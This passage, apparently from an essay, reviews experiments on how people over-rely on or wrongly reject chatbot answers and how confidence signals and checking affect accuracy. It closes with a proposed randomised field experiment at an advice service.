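Lower trust was the right response to an assistant that recommended ginger over chemotherapy. A test that also included true claims would show whether checking made people better at telling true claims from false ones or just more suspicious.

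Designers can also force people to stop and think, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the model's. Liu and colleagues note that such measures add mental effort and can lead people to reject good advice. A short delay before a medical dose may be worth these drawbacks, but the same delay before every reply would probably annoy people and make them look for another chatbot.

Good information about uncertainty can improve decisions. In an earlier experiment, Marusich and other researchers found that people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was than when they saw only the prediction. The predictions came from a conventional classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, and its uncertainty is easier to measure than a chatbot's.

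The evidence on chatbots is more mixed. In 2024 Kim and others tested first-person expressions of uncertainty in AI answers to medical questions, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that such signals affect over-reliance. But according to Yazan and colleagues, people with access to the AI looked things up less and got fewer questions right than people without it. Searching the web reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but not to the level of the people without AI.

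### Rejecting good answers

People lose a lot of accuracy by rejecting correct answers, although over-reliance gets most of the attention. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, 70% of the people who saw GPT-4o's predictions without explanations would have done at least as well by following the model every time. Bo, Wan and Anderson likewise found that people did better with a model's help than without it, but worse than the model alone.

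Steyvers and colleagues' participants also lost accuracy when they overruled the model. They chose a different answer 18% of the time, and on those questions they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Picking one of the three other options at random would have been right only about 20% of the time, so the participants did know something about the subject.

Yazan and colleagues found the same problem among people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. They were better at rejecting wrong answers, but they rejected many right ones too. (Participants gave this rating after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had already found a source that disagreed.)

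Participants who generally trusted chatbots more showed the opposite pattern. They were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Over all six questions, these differences roughly cancelled out, but half of the chatbot's answers were wrong by design. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, the more trusting participants would probably have been more accurate overall.

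Distrust was also more common than trust. When the researchers asked how people had decided whether to believe the chatbot, 31 said they distrusted chatbots by default and 19 said they trusted them. One participant wrote that the chatbot's answers "were mostly wrong". This was roughly right, since half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, but it would be a poor reason to reject the answers of a more accurate system.

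Hedging correct answers can make under-reliance worse. More than a third of the hedged answers that Sadi and colleagues collected from open models were right. A reader who rejected only the hedged answers would have lost those correct ones and still accepted most of the errors, which were not hedged.

### Which of the four rules people can follow

The most natural rule for people is to trust a chatbot's answer as much as its stated confidence suggests, because they adjust to phrases such as "I am not sure" without training. But they also respond to length and friendliness, and they treat an answer with no hedge as certain. The rule would work only if developers made the wording match a reliable internal signal and readers had an easy way to check the doubtful answers.

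None of these experiments tested how people use a chatbot's published error rates, so they provide less evidence about relying on a measured record. The closest was Marusich and colleagues' experiment, in which participants could keep a rough tally of the model's successes. Those who saw no explanation followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but that may be due more to common sense about students and incomes than to the tally.

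A person can probably use a chatbot's record once, when choosing a chatbot or deciding which jobs to give it. They are much less likely to remember separate error rates for tax, medicine and history and apply them to each reply. An organisation could do that more easily by building the rates into its software.

These experiments haven't fairly tested whether people check answers more when the stakes are higher, because the participants had little to lose. Yazan and colleagues paid them £0.10 per question. Even when the claims were about cancer treatment, half the people given a choice didn't check them, but nobody's treatment depended on the answer. People might be more careful about their own prescriptions.

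The 82 people who checked websites for all six questions give some reason for optimism about this rule, because they show that people can check routinely, at least in a short experiment. A routine such as "always look up a dose" also lets a person decide to check before reading a convincing answer. Estimating the risk afresh after each fluent answer is probably much harder.

Making institutions responsible for checking doesn't avoid these problems, because their reviewers read the same fluent text as everyone else. Doing so helps most when the institution specifies what to check and against which source, as courts do when they require lawyers to read the cases they cite. A reviewer told only to "review the output carefully" has to rely on impressions, and readers who did that in a study by Steyvers and colleagues judged little better than chance.

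On this evidence, the most practical approach is to decide what to check by how serious an error would be, with a short list of things that always need checking and an employer or profession that makes sure people check them. Accurate confidence signals could then reduce the checking needed for everything else. But this judgment rests on short experiments, mostly with paid volunteers, and could be wrong in a real workplace.

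### A field experiment to compare them

A large advice service, such as an insurer's help desk, could test the rules directly. Suppose its staff draft replies to customers with a chatbot. The service would assign staff at random to one of five groups:

| Group | What staff get |
|---|---|
| Comparison | The usual chatbot |
| Stated confidence | A phrase beside each answer, matched to how often such answers have been right |
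| Measured record | The chatbot's recent error rate on that type of question |
| Stakes | A list of topics on which a mistake would be costly, with a request to look those up |
| Institutional duty | The same list, and software that holds back a reply on those topics until a second person has confirmed it against a source |

Auditors who didn't know which group each staff member was in would check a random sample of the chatbot's original answers and compare them with what staff sent. They would record over-reliance, under-reliance, the time spent checking and the cost of each error. The experiment should last at least six months, because people may follow a new instruction for two weeks and then forget it.

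The audit would have to be large, since a good chatbot rarely makes errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 70% to 50%, the auditors would need about 93 wrong answers in each group. If 5% of answers were wrong, they would have to audit about 1,900 answers per group, or more than 9,000 in all. The real number would be higher, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

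The best rule would be the one with the lowest total cost, counting checks, errors and good answers that staff rejected. If the stakes group caught nearly as many costly errors as the group with the software, that would show people can follow the rule without being forced to. If staff ignored the list after a few weeks and only the software kept errors down, the service would have to make the check a required part of the job.
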